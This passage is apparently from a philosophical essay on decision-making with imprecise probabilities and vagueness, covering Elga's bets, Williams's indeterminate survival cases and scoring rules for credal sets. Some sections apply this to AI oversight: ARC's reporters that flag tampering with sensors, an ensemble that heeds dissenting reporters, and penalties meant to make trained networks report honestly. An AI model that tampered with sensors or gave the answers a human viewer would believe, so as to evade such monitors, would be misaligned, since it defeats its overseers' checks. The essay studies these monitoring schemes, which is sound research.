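Elga's objection to both involves Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is now considering B. In the other, she is considering B but nobody offered her A. Her opinion about rain and the possible payoffs of taking or refusing B are the same in both situations. Yet under either proposal she may refuse B in the second situation but not in the first. Elga thinks that if she doesn't mind breaking a plan, the plan gives her no reason to take B. Resolute choice theorists disagree, because people who keep to their plans often do better overall.

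### Looking ahead to the second bet

The table shows each bet in isolation, but you know that B is coming. In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Elga claimed that maximin can permit refusing both bets. He withdraws the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting Teddy Seidenfeld and a paper by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich.

The correction is to reason backwards from the second choice. If you have already taken A, taking B guarantees $5, whereas stopping could be worth as little as −$5, so maximin requires you to take B. If you have refused A, taking B could be worth as little as −$7.50 and refusing it is worth $0, so you refuse. You can foresee all this when Elga offers you A, so you are choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, and you take A and then B.

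Sally's case doesn't count against this rule. She would refuse B if it were offered alone or after she had refused A. She would accept B after accepting A because a win on one bet would then offset a loss on the other, which matters to someone who judges options by their lowest expected value.

According to Chandler, the argument assumes that you know your own credal set, remember what you chose, and are certain that your opinion about H will stay the same and that you will follow the rule next time. Chandler proves that, under these conditions, a follower of maximin never refuses both bets, whatever the range for H. Chandler leaves maximax open, but the same backward reasoning works with our numbers. After taking A you would stop, hoping for $12.50, and after refusing A you would take B, hoping for $10. You therefore take A alone. The Hurwicz rule leads to A alone if w is below 3/7 and to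 both bets if w is above 3/7.

Looking ahead doesn't help with the three permissive rules, because they don't determine what you will do about B. Chandler's example uses a set of two functions, one giving H probability 0 and the other 1, like the set for the half-replaced chair. Suppose you think you are equally likely to take or refuse B whatever you do about A. On the function that gives H probability 1, refusing A leads to $15 or nothing, an average of $7.50, and taking A leads to $5 or −$10, an average of −$2.50. Refusing A is therefore E-admissible. Once you have refused A, refusing B is also E-admissible, because it is best on the other function.

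Maximin forbids refusing both bets and still lets the set of probabilities affect what a person chooses, so Elga's claim that no rule does both is false as it stands. A person following maximin would pay at most $10 for the $100 ticket and sell it for no less than $80, which nobody with an exact credence would do. But those prices are exact, so the complaint about the midpoint rule partly applies to maximin too. Elga also notes that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information, as Mark's rule did.

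### People who decide on a whim

In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) attacks the assumption that you can predict your own choice about B. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day, and your probability for rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. You would reliably buy the ticket at 5 cents and reliably refuse it at 90 cents. At 45 cents, whether you buy it might depend on your mood or something irrelevant in the room, and you could easily have done the opposite with the same evidence. Mahtani compares this with guessing whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets. If you would decide about B in the same way, you can't work out in advance what you will do, so you can't begin the backward reasoning.

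Mahtani regards such instability as a typical sign of an inexact credence. A good rule should preserve it and still explain why sensible people wouldn't refuse both of Elga's bets. Maximin fails because it removes the instability. Proposals about plans and sequences may succeed, since they can let people waver in general but require consistency in special cases. Elga's own view, that rational people always have exact credences and bet accordingly, also has a drawback, since it implies that nearly everyone is irrational nearly all the time.

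This is a strong objection to maximin as an account of how ordinary people behave. It has less force for a machine, because a program that always applies maximin can predict its own choices. It also has less force when the set comes from precisifications. The set then contains several functions because a word has several acceptable meanings, and a person's belief that it does can be quite stable.

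### One function for the whole sequence

As Bradley (2019) explains in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Sarah Moss thinks that if you have a credal set, you "identify with" one of its functions and act on it. You may later change your mind and identify with another, but this is rare and unlikely to happen in the moment between bets A and B. As long as you stay with one function, you won't refuse both bets.

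Under Rohan Sud's rule, you avoid any act that could become part of a bad sequence, meaning one that is not best on any probability function in the set. Refusing A could lead to refusing both bets, which is a bad sequence, whereas taking A can't, so you must take A. According to Bradley, this rule fails in a similar problem that Peter Hammond published in 1988, where each first step could lead to a bad sequence.

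Bradley's own counterexample presents the two choices about Ellsberg's urn in sequence. Only the share of red balls, one third, is known. You choose first between bets on red and black, and then between bets on "not black" and "not red". Each bet pays 1 if it wins. A separate draw decides each choice, and you choose both times before seeing either ball. Maximin requires the usual preferences for the bets with known chances, "red" and "not red", because their lowest expected values are higher: 1/3 for red and 0 for black, then 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not black".

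Moss's and Sud's theories can't justify these preferences, because no single probability function fits both of them. A function that gives black exactly 1/3 makes both choices ties, but then a tiny bonus on the black bet should change your first choice, and people with these preferences would often ignore the bonus. The requirement to act on one function throughout rules out this caution about unknown chances as well as refusing both of Elga's bets.

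Bradley thinks the failure is serious because Ellsberg's urn is a common reason for using credal sets. It matters less here, because the argument for one function per precisification does not rely on people's dislike of unknown chances.

### Whether refusing both is irrational

All these replies accept that you shouldn't refuse both bets. Elga admits he has no further argument for this and asks readers to imagine someone refusing both. Levi had discussed a similar case years before and accepted that a rational person might act on different functions in the two choices. Chandler points out that Elga's premise doesn't follow from the familiar principle that you shouldn't choose an option that is worse than another whatever happens, because although taking both bets is better than taking neither whatever happens, you never face a choice between those two options.

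Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, hold that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. As Bradley reports their view, a rule is defective if it requires choices that leave you certainly worse off, but not if it merely allows them. By this standard, maximin fails if you apply it to each bet separately, and the three permissive rules pass. Weirich (2021), in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, also defends a permissive rule, under which you may choose any act that is best on some permitted combination of probabilities and values. He argues that nothing supports a stricter requirement, provided the outcomes we evaluate already include the risk involved.

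I see no contradiction in a person refusing both bets, but a designer might still want to prevent a system from doing so. A system free to refuse both will sometimes do so, and if it is offered thousands of such pairs, it will give up a lot of guaranteed gains.

Part of the disagreement is about incomplete preferences. Someone can fail to prefer either of two options without thinking them equally good. If you thought bet A exactly as good as refusing it, an extra $1 would make you prefer A. But with the extra $1, A's expected value still ranges from −$4 to $13.50, so under a permissive rule you may still have no preference. Bradley's encyclopedia entry adds that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods can be compared in value, which seems too strong a conclusion to get from two bets.

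The argument still has supporters, such as Vasco Grilo, who uses it in a 2026 forum post on Elga's paper to dismiss the view that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other. That view depends on inexact probabilities. But Elga concedes that maximin with foresight avoids the trap, and if it does, the bets alone can't refute inexact probabilities. Opponents of the view Grilo dismisses would do better to argue that maximin is a bad rule or that our evidence is less thin than it seems.

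Another critic, replying to the forum question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, would first try a single probability with a note on how easily it might change. This could work for rain, but it works badly for a borderline case like the half-replaced chair, because "0.5, and nothing will change it" would also describe a fair coin toss whose result nobody will ever see.

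### When it is indeterminate what you may do

Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, treats permissibility the way supervaluationists treat baldness. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

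Taking bet A is permissible at 0.1 but not at 0.8, so its status is indeterminate. Refusing A, taking B and refusing B are each indeterminate too. But at least one refusal is a mistake on every function, so refusing both bets is determinately impermissible, just as "The blob is pink and red" is false although each half of it is indeterminate.

Roberts (2013) defends a similar view in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* and applies it to Sally. Suppose she has refused A and is now offered B. At a probability of 0.8, refusing A was right and she must take B. At 0.1, refusing A was a mistake, and taking B would be another, because B is worth −$7.50. So it is indeterminate whether she must take B. The verdicts on B would be the same if nobody had offered her A. Rationality therefore requires the same thing of her either way, as Elga insisted it should, although it is indeterminate what that is.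 If she refuses both bets, she has determinately made a mistake, but it is indeterminate which refusal was the mistake.

In a single choice, Rinard's view and E-admissibility exclude exactly the same acts, but they differ about the acts that remain. Under E-admissibility, refusing A is permissible for Sally, and so is refusing B, whereas on Rinard's view neither refusal is determinately permissible.

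Roberts thinks this answer to Elga is available only if the set represents vagueness. For thin evidence, that means agreeing with Mahtani that the word "credence" is vague, and anyone who thinks a credence can be a definite range of numbers will object. A set built from precisifications doesn't require this view of credence, because the vague word is in the question itself. Suppose an owner has promised to return the same chair, and someone has since replaced half its parts. "Handing over this chair keeps the promise" is true on the loose precisification and false on the strict one. If what the owner may do depends on keeping the promise, we should expect "The owner may hand over this chair" to be indeterminate too.

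### Betting on the half-replaced chair

When a claim is vague, the certain gain in Elga's argument depends on whoever settles the bets using the same precisification for both. Suppose the owner of the half-replaced chair can enter it at two antiques fairs, one that gives prizes only to original chairs and one that gives them only to rebuilt chairs. Each entry costs $10 and each prize is $25, so the owner faces Elga's two bets, with H as "It is the same chair". If one judge uses one meaning at both fairs, entering both brings in $5 for certain. If two judges use different meanings, the owner could gain $30 or lose $20.

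In either case, the owner is really betting on what the judges will decide, which is a matter of fact. Their past decisions are evidence about it, and the owner may reasonably average over the possible meanings, as the reporter did with the guard's remark.

The case is harder when no judge will rule and the owner cares about the vague matter itself. Suppose the same payoffs, in whatever units the owner values, depend on whether it is the same chair. Taking both bets is worth 5 on every precisification, but it is never best, because the best choice is A alone on the strict one and B alone on the loose one, each worth 15. On Rinard's view, taking both is determinately impermissible, and so is refusing both. Either way the owner has determinately made exactly one mistake, yet taking both leaves the owner 5 better off than refusing both, whatever "same chair" means.

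This seems to me a more serious problem for Rinard's view than the Ellsberg preferences, since it excludes taking both bets, which is the only safe plan. E-admissibility has the same defect here. The problem doesn't arise with Elga's original range, because taking both is best on every function that assigns a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Taking the convex hull of the chair's set would add such functions, but they represent opinions that no precisification supports. Maximality permits taking both without these added functions, because neither single bet is better than taking both on both meanings. Maximin requires taking both.

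Rinard's view also gives little help to someone who has to act now. The owner who has promised to return the chair learns that it is indeterminate whether handing it over is permissible and whether keeping it is. An automated system in that position needs a further rule before it can act. The owner's best response is often to ask the person who received the promise which meaning they care about. When nobody can supply a meaning, the chooser needs another way to decide. Williams's *Decision making under indeterminacy* proposes rules for such choices.

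## A patient whose survival is indeterminate: choosing when no inspection can help

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined a machine called the Cabinet. A person called Alpha goes in, and a person called Omega later comes out. The machine changes its occupant just enough that Omega is neither clearly Alpha nor clearly someone else. Even if Alpha knows what will happen to every particle in his body, it is indeterminate whether he will survive.

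In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, J. Robert G. Williams adds a choice that is good only if Alpha survives. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers to take $100 from him now and give Omega thousands later. If Alpha refuses, he will spend the money on a last party. Williams assigns −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, +100 to the years after it, +100 to the riches and +10 to the party. If Alpha invests, the broker will come back and offer to cancel the deal and refund half his money, which would pay for a party worth +5.

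| Plan | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega | Average, with equal weights | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 | −40 | −90 |
| Invest, then cancel | 5 | −95 | −45 | −95 |

Williams compares this with a machine that is equally likely to leave Alpha unharmed or to destroy him and build a replacement. For that machine, the averages would be ordinary expected values, and Alpha should invest. But with the Cabinet, the two columns describe the same physical events under different ways of making "the same person" precise.

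Alpha could average over the precisifications anyway and invest if "Alpha is Omega" has a weight above 0.1. If he follows maximin and acts on the worst precisification, he refuses however large the prize is, because Omega's money is worth nothing to him if he isn't Omega. Williams himself proposes that Alpha may choose freely between investing and refusing, provided that his later choices fit the first.

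### Choosing at will and keeping to the choice

Williams starts from a rule called Caprice. For a single choice, it is the same as Levi's E-admissibility, so Alpha may do whatever is best on at least one precisification. Since Caprice would let Alpha refuse every time, Williams adds Randomize, which requires the chance of choosing an act to equal the share of precisifications on which that act is best. If we could wipe Alpha's memory and repeat the offer, he would sometimes invest and sometimes refuse.

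Williams reaches this view by elimination. Suppose what matters to Alpha is whether he will be Omega. If he refused every such offer, he would be treating Omega as somebody else, and if he accepted every one, he would be treating Omega as himself. Either way, he would be treating an indeterminate question as if it had a determinate answer. Alpha could instead invest only when the prize is large enough, but Williams thinks this fits only epistemicism or a view on which truth comes in degrees.

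The argument against always refusing is weaker than it looks, because someone can refuse to pay to enrich Omega without treating him simply as somebody else. Suppose the broker threatened to have Omega tortured unless Alpha paid $100. If Alpha followed maximin, he would pay to protect Omega, because the worst case is now the one in which Alpha is Omega.

Choosing freely also leads to a version of the trap in Elga's two bets. Once Alpha has invested, cancelling is best if he isn't Omega, so Caprice permits it. If he tossed a fair coin for each choice, he would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time. Investing and then cancelling leaves him 5 worse off than refusing at the start, whether or not he is Omega.

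Williams's solution is to track which precisifications remain. Each act removes those on which it was a mistake, and every later act must be best on at least one of the rest. Investing removes the precisification on which Alpha is not Omega, so Alpha must then turn down the refund.

Elga rejected a similar rule for bets on rain, because refusing a bet is no evidence about the weather. Williams has two replies. The first is that the record guides only Alpha's actions and leaves his opinion unchanged. The second, which Williams calls "mind-making", is that Alpha does make up his mind that he will survive, on arbitrary grounds, because he was forced to act. This would be strange for rain but is less strange for a vague word, where no fact could prove him wrong. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* opposes Williams's theory and holds that no rule of rationality is essentially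 about how a person's states at different times fit together.

Elga also found a difficulty for people who know that they will choose at random. Suppose the broker adds 1 to Alpha's payoff if Alpha waits five minutes before deciding, which looks like a free gain. If Alpha expects to invest or refuse with equal chances, waiting is worth 56 if he is Omega, less than the 100 from investing now, and −94 if he isn't, less than the −90 from refusing now. The rule therefore forbids waiting, because it isn't the best option on either precisification.

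On the mind-making view, each precisification assumes that Alpha will later do what it recommends. Waiting is then worth 101 or −89, and the rule requires it. The rule still forbids letting a coin decide for the same bonus, though this gives Alpha the same chances. Williams defends the difference by pointing out that a choice commits Alpha, whereas a coin toss doesn't settle what he should do about the refund. The distinction is weak for a computer program, which chooses at random by drawing a random number. The program could just as easily toss a coin and record the result as a commitment. The commitment protects it from investing and then cancelling, and would work equally well if the first choice were not random.

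### When averaging is right for Alpha

*Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (Williams 2014) gives a different answer for the same machine. It starts from Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, such as shared memories, which comes in degrees. If Omega is connected to Alpha to degree 0.7, Alpha should give Omega's future 0.7 times the weight he would give his own. Omega's years are worth 200 with the riches and 100 without. Investing is worth −100 + 0.7 × 200 = 40, and refusing is worth −90 + 0.7 × 100 = −20, so Alpha should invest.

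Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters. Williams asks what would have to be true if Alpha cared about being Omega and scaled his concern in this way. Alpha's credence in being Omega would have to equal the share of precisifications on which he is Omega, which is 0.7 here.

This gives the weights a source, which the average for the half-replaced chair lacked. But it works only because connectedness comes in degrees and Alpha cares about Omega in proportion to the degree of connectedness. Few vague words come with a quantity like that. For a chair, the share of original parts might serve if the owner thought that a chair with 60% of its original parts was worth 60% as much, but that figure wouldn't help an owner who had promised to return the same chair.

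Williams can defend both answers because he doesn't think knowing a claim is indeterminate commits us to any one attitude towards it. Bowen, in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, quotes Williams's 2012 paper *Indeterminacy and normative silence*, according to which general norms about truth place "simply no constraints" on the ideal attitude to an indeterminate claim. Bowen prefers a "modest pluralism", on which no single attitude is compulsory but a rational person must have an ordinary probability function, a set of them or a set of such sets. This would rule out Field's credences of 0 that Harry is bald and 0 that he isn't.

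If either of them is right, the overseer should not necessarily average when a reporter establishes that a question is indeterminate. Whether to average depends on what the overseer cares about, and the reporter may not have that information.

### A compromise that neither meaning recommends

Williams ends with a patient on the borderline between life and death. The doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. To put numbers on the choice, suppose that the treatments cost 60 and 20, and that if the patient is alive, giving no treatment means a loss of 100 and giving the cheap one means a loss of 50 on top of its cost.

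| | Patient is alive | Patient is dead | Average, with equal weights | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent treatment | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Cheap treatment | −70 | −20 | −45 | −70 |
| No treatment | −100 | 0 | −50 | −100 |

Doctors who average choose the cheap treatment, and those who act on the worst precisification choose the excellent one. On Williams's account, doctors may choose the excellent treatment or no treatment, but not the cheap one, because it isn't best on either meaning of "alive". Williams accepts this result. The cheap treatment can be a sensible hedge for doctors who don't know whether the patient is alive, but he thinks hedging is inappropriate when the answer is indeterminate.

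This is hard to accept as a policy for a hospital. If the doctors choose at random between the excellent treatment and none, with equal chances, their expected loss is 80 if the patient is alive and 30 if the patient is dead. With the cheap treatment, the losses are only 70 and 20, so it is better on both meanings. Williams could reply that the doctors will end up taking one option, not a mixture of two. But a hospital board writing the policy in advance does have to compare the random policy with the cheap treatment.

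Consistency is easier to defend. Suppose the night staff begin the excellent treatment, and the day staff stop it after spending 30. The loss is then 130 if the patient is alive and 30 if not, which is worse than no treatment whichever meaning of "alive" is used. Each team may have had a reasonable view of what "alive" means, but they would have done better to keep to one view.

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams surveys three broad families of views about moral choices of this kind and thinks it is too early to tell which will succeed.

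### What an inspection is worth

Now suppose the patient is either clearly alive or clearly dead, and the doctors don't know which but think the two equally likely. Without more information, their best choice is the cheap treatment, which has an expected loss of 45. A perfect scan would let them give the excellent treatment if the patient was alive and no treatment if not, reducing the expected loss to 30. They should therefore be willing to pay up to 15 for the scan.

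If the case is purely indeterminate, the scan is worth nothing. The doctors already know the state of every organ, so the scan's result couldn't change what they do under any of the policies.

The doctors would do better to ask which feature of being alive matters. Suppose the patient's heart beats unaided but the patient will never be conscious again. The family may remember whether the patient would have wanted treatment in that state, which is an ordinary matter of fact even though whether the patient is alive is not. If the doctors think either answer equally likely, and the patient's wishes determine which column of the table counts, asking the family is worth 15, by the same calculation as for the scan.

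If nobody knows the patient's wishes, the hospital may have to decide what it will count as being alive. This decision stops the day staff from undoing the night staff's work, though it reveals no new fact about the patient. The hospital has to base it on reasons for caring about one feature more than another. Calling such patients dead to save money would not change what the hospital owes them.

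Ignorance and indeterminacy often occur together. Suppose a scan has a 40% chance of showing that the patient is clearly alive, a 40% chance of showing that the patient is clearly dead, and a 20% chance of showing a borderline case. For doctors who average in borderline cases, the expected loss with the scan is 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 45 = 33, so the scan is worth up to 12. If the scan shows a borderline case, they should stop scanning and talk to the family.

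### Ambiguity as a warning

ARC argues that it doesn't need correct answers in such cases because, if it is ever ambiguous whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. An overseer who accepts this reasoning can reject any plan that would lead to an ambiguous outcome. In effect, the overseer acts on the worst precisification, because a plan passes only if people are alive and well on every precisification.

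Rejecting ambiguous plans works best when an AI has many possible plans and at least one of them keeps everybody clearly safe, because the AI then gives up little. Christiano and colleagues have this situation in mind when they compare a good future to the diamond in the vault. AI systems only have to protect people and leave them room to become wiser, so that people can answer the hard questions later.

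Acting on the worst precisification also avoids a danger in choosing freely but consistently. Williams imagines someone going through 99 borderline patches of colour, from nearly red to nearly orange, and saying whether each is red. The cutoff could fall in 100 places, and each time the person calls a patch red, they rule out one of them. After 90 patches ten are left, and nine of them make the next patch red, so the chance of calling it red is 9 in 10, although it is distinctly orange. The person has only a 10% chance of getting that far, but at nearly every step they are more likely than not to call the next patch red.

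An overseer who only had to be consistent with earlier approvals would be in the same position when approving a series of alterations to people's brains, each slightly larger than the last. An overseer who acts on the worst precisification stops at the first alteration that would end the person under at least one acceptable meaning of "survival".

As with the chair, ARC wants to know why people seem to be alive and well. In one of its examples, somebody asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". If a tiny machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and worked out the answer, it is plainly wrong to say that he answered because he learned it at school, and we can see this without deciding whether he is still Bob. (If Bob picks 7 as a random number because machines in his brain nudged him, ARC would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no better account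 of such choices.) We can ask the same question about the Cabinet. It is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, but Omega undoubtedly resembles him because of what the machine did.

The argument is less useful when something has gone wrong before the overseer is asked. With the borderline patient, every option, including no treatment, leaves it ambiguous whether anyone is alive. A rule that rejects all plans with ambiguous outcomes would reject every option, and the doctors would still have to choose one.

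It would also forbid harmless things. "Healthy" and "happy" have borderline cases in ordinary life, such as a person with mild hay fever, and no plan for a large population could avoid them all. ARC's list of alarming possibilities includes people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. Some people with Parkinson's disease already have implants that stimulate their brain cells to reduce tremor. The implants help, even though these patients no longer move their own hands in a strict enough sense, and anyone who asked why their hands are steady would also find an unusual explanation.

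A better rule might compare the outcome with how things stand now. A drug that turns a clearly ill person into a borderline healthy one makes things better on some precisifications and worse on none, so an overseer can approve it. The alarming plans are those that make it ambiguous whether someone who is now clearly alive and well would remain so. The rule would still block the brain implant if the precisifications included the strict meaning of "moving their own hands", and then someone, preferably the patient, would have to weigh that loss against the benefit.

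### Several reporters are not several meanings

Christiano and colleagues also say that if they had to handle a powerful AI with little preparation, they would train several reporters, varying the network designs, the training data and the penalties that steer training towards one kind of solution. They would treat an action as problematic if any of the reporters reported tampering.

They would heed even a single reporter that disagrees with the rest, because a reporter that fails in an unfamiliar situation will probably give the answer that a person watching the video would believe. If the video shows a safe diamond, a reporter that fails this way will answer that the diamond is safe. An alarm that no human viewer would have raised is therefore more likely to come from a reporter that is working properly. They add that this argument no longer holds if training rewards any reporter for frightening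 answers or simply for being different.

Disagreement among ARC's reporters means something different from disagreement among precisifications, even though heeding any reporter that objects looks much like heeding any precisification that does. The reporters are trained differently but mean the same thing by "tampering". If one reports tampering and another denies it, in a clear case at least one of them is wrong, and it is worth sending somebody to look at the camera. When two precisifications disagree about the patient, neither is wrong. A set with one function per precisification is also diverse by design, so a "no" on the strictest meaning of "alive" is not a sign that anyone has hidden anything, and ARC's reason for trusting a dissenter doesn't carry over.

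An overseer could use both kinds of variety by having each reporter answer separately for each meaning of "alive". If two reporters agree that the patient is alive if a heartbeat is enough and not alive if consciousness is required, the doctors should talk to the family. If one reporter instead says that the patient is not alive on either meaning, the heart monitor may be showing a false signal, and a nurse should check the patient's pulse.

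Reporters' answers may not distinguish the two situations if each answer is only a single yes or no. ARC recommends collecting training data from different people because they might make different mistakes, but those people may also use "alive" differently. If one reporter learns from people who think a heartbeat is enough to count as alive and another learns from people who don't, they will disagree about the patient even if both are honest and the monitor is working.

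## A forecaster paid by results: can an honest set be rewarded?

A reporter that answers separately for each meaning of "alive" helps the doctors only if its answers are honest. Training adjusts a network to lower a penalty computed from its answers, so a designer who wants honesty needs a penalty that is lowest for honest answers. Statisticians have long had such penalties for single probabilities, but several theorems rule out anything quite like them for sets.

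### Squared error and a single credence

A scoring rule is a formula that pays or penalises a forecast after the event. The best-known one, the Brier score, counts the outcome as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty is the squared difference between the outcome and the forecast. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is p and she reports q. She expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

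Her report affects only the last term, which is 0 if she reports her true credence and positive otherwise. If her credence is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.25 if she reports 0.5 or 0.9. A rule is strictly proper if, as here, only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty.

Some reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.3 for reporting 1, so she would do best to exaggerate.

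De Finetti first measured credences by bets, but he also had a reason to prefer penalties set by a scoring rule, which involve no opponent who might know more than the forecaster. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with bets in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. They describe a bookmaker who must name one price for buying or selling a bet and suspects that the customer already knows the answer. Against such a customer, any price between 0 and 1 is sure to lose money, so the bookmaker names 0 or 1, whichever seems the better guess. If he may name separate buying and selling prices, he can offer to buy at 0 and sell at 1 and be certain to lose nothing. Those prices are the lower and upper probabilities of the vacuous set, so betting against an expert encourages people to report total ignorance.

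### Two demands that conflict

Now suppose a forecaster's credal set for rain contains every probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Her expected penalty depends on which probability function in the set we use to calculate it, so we have to define when honesty is her best policy. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, require an honest report to do at least as well as any other report under every function in her set. For example, reporting "0.4 to 0.6" must do at least as well as reporting "exactly 0.5" when judged by the function that gives rain a probability of 0.5.

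A second forecaster has a credence of exactly 0.5. For him, reporting "exactly 0.5" must do strictly better than reporting "0.4 to 0.6", again judged by a probability of 0.5.

No rule can meet both demands. The penalty depends only on the report and the weather, so it can't treat the two forecasters differently. Both demands compare the same two reports using the same probability, but the first requires the range to do at least as well as the single number, and the second requires it to do worse. The same conflict arises for any set with more than one member.

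Allowing ties removes the contradiction but leaves almost nothing of the rule. The range and the single number must then do equally well, judged by 0.5. The vacuous set contains every probability, so it must tie with every exact credence in the same way. Singh and colleagues conclude that the rule has to give every report the same score. (Strictly, it could still add a penalty for forecasters who were certain and wrong.)

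### What the theorems assume

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published the first well-known result of this kind in 2012. They showed that a strictly proper scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities cannot be continuous, so an arbitrarily small change in the report can sometimes make the penalty jump. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the theorem in *Scoring imprecise credences*, using a proof based on counting dimensions.

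A range consists of two numbers, so we can draw each possible report as a point in a triangle. The penalty if the claim is true is one number, a point on a line. Suppose two different ranges had the same penalty if the claim was true. One of them would do at least as well as the other if the claim was false, and therefore at least as well whatever the truth. Someone whose honest report was the other range would then have no reason to avoid this one. To make honesty the only best policy, the rule must give every range a different penalty if the claim is true. But no continuous function can map a triangle into a line without sending two points to the same place. (Removing an inner point cuts a line in two, whereas a triangle with a point missing is still in one piece.)

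Singh and colleagues don't assume continuity, but they do require honesty to do at least as well on every function in the set. The 2012 theorem also assumes that people with exact credences maximise expected value, but rejecting that assumption doesn't help. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's proof needs only the weaker principle that an option is acceptable if it does at least as well as an acceptable one whatever the truth. They also allow infinite penalties. A penalty that jumps only in a few special places, such as where a range shrinks to a single number, wouldn't be enough either, because the rule would have to be discontinuous in every region of the triangle, however small. Their theorem also covers belief functions, so credences like Field's are no easier to reward.

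In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) argues that philosophers who derive all norms of belief from the aim of being accurate must reject any requirement to have inexact credences, and that even permitting them causes trouble. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, this argument makes stronger assumptions about rational choice than theirs does and weaker ones about how to measure accuracy. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* reaches a less sweeping conclusion, that some measures of accuracy do favour sets, but only when combined with some rules of choice.

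### Settling for a tie

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would require only that honesty be among the best policies, rather than the only best one. They add some natural conditions, such as that a range should get a lower penalty than another if all its members are closer to the truth, and that adding members further from the truth to a range shouldn't lower its penalty. They then prove that any rule meeting all these requirements must give a range the same penalty as some single number inside it.

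The vacuous set shows why. Suppose its penalty is 0.36 whether the claim is true or false. The Brier penalty for reporting 0.5 is 0.25 either way, so nobody should ever report the vacuous set. If the vacuous set's penalty were 0.16 either way, nobody should ever report 0.5. Both reports can be acceptable to somebody only if the vacuous set has the same pair of penalties as some single probability.

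Scoring each range by its midpoint meets all the conditions, but it gives the vacuous set the same penalty as a credence of 0.5. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler admit that such a rule is useless to an experimenter who wants to find out what somebody believes. This doesn't trouble them as philosophers, because they think people should have inexact credences when their evidence is poor, whether or not this makes them more accurate. In one of their examples, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur had mutton-chop whiskers, while another person believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president had them. Their beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian has better evidence.

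This may justify having a credal set, but it gives a trainer no way to reward one. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, point out a related defect of the standard ways of measuring accuracy, which make it rational to switch between exact and inexact credences without new evidence. On the alternative they propose, switching from an exact credence to an inexact one without a reason is always irrational, though the reverse can be rational. A network trained on midpoint scores could likewise change its answer from "0.4 to 0.6" to "exactly 0.5" between versions without changing its penalty.

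Joyce would instead give up the assumption that the inaccuracy of a set is one number. If a credence ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, its inaccuracy could also be a range, with one value for each probability function in the set. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that the same reasoning would apply to someone with exact credences who is right about the weather in Seattle and wrong about the geography of Germany. Any single figure for that person's accuracy depends on how much we care about each subject. A range would be difficult to use in training, because an ordinary training algorithm requires one number to lower.

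The philosopher Jason Konek argues, as Singh and colleagues report, that the lack of a perfect scoring rule is part of having imprecise beliefs. He proposes a family of rules based on the Hurwicz criterion, one for each degree of pessimism. Ideally, each reasonable set of beliefs would be unbeaten under some rule in the family. That would be a good answer to someone who thinks credal sets are never sensible. But a trainer must choose a rule before knowing which set is right, and Singh and colleagues show that dishonest reports can still tie with honest ones under the Hurwicz criterion.

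### Counting how often a range is right

A trainer might judge a long series of forecasts instead of penalizing each one. Exact forecasts are calibrated if, for instance, it rains on about 30% of the days given a probability of 0.3. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a looser test for ranges. The forecasts pass if the number of events that happened lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper probabilities. Ten forecasts of "0.2 to 0.6" for rain pass if it rains on two to six of the days.

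A forecaster who always reports "0 to 1" passes every time, because the number of rainy days in ten can't be below zero or above ten. So this test can detect a range that is too narrow but not one that is too wide. For exact forecasts, strictly proper penalties and calibration favour the same forecasts. Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson found in 2024 that for sets the two can favour different ones. They too considered how the forecasts would be used, but only by a decision-maker who looks at the worst case.

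Adding a bonus for narrow ranges would discourage empty answers, but a reporter could also earn it by answering 0.5 about the half-replaced chair.

### A share of the decision-maker's payoff

Singh and colleagues think forecasters can't decide what to report because nobody has told them how the forecast will be used. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert has to choose what share of the seats to cover. Her loss is the squared difference between that share and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If she has a single probability of rain, she should cover a share of the seats equal to that probability. With a set of probabilities, she also needs an aggregation rule, which combines the expected losses under each probability into one ranking of her options.

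The scheme has four steps:

- the organiser tells the forecaster which aggregation rule she will use;
- the forecaster reports a set;
- the organiser chooses the best option for that set under the rule;
- after the concert, the forecaster gets a fixed fee plus a share of the organiser's payoff.

The forecaster can now compare reports by applying the same rule to his own set. No report can do better than an honest one, because if the organiser has his true set, she will choose what he considers best under that rule, and a false report can at most lead her to the same choice.

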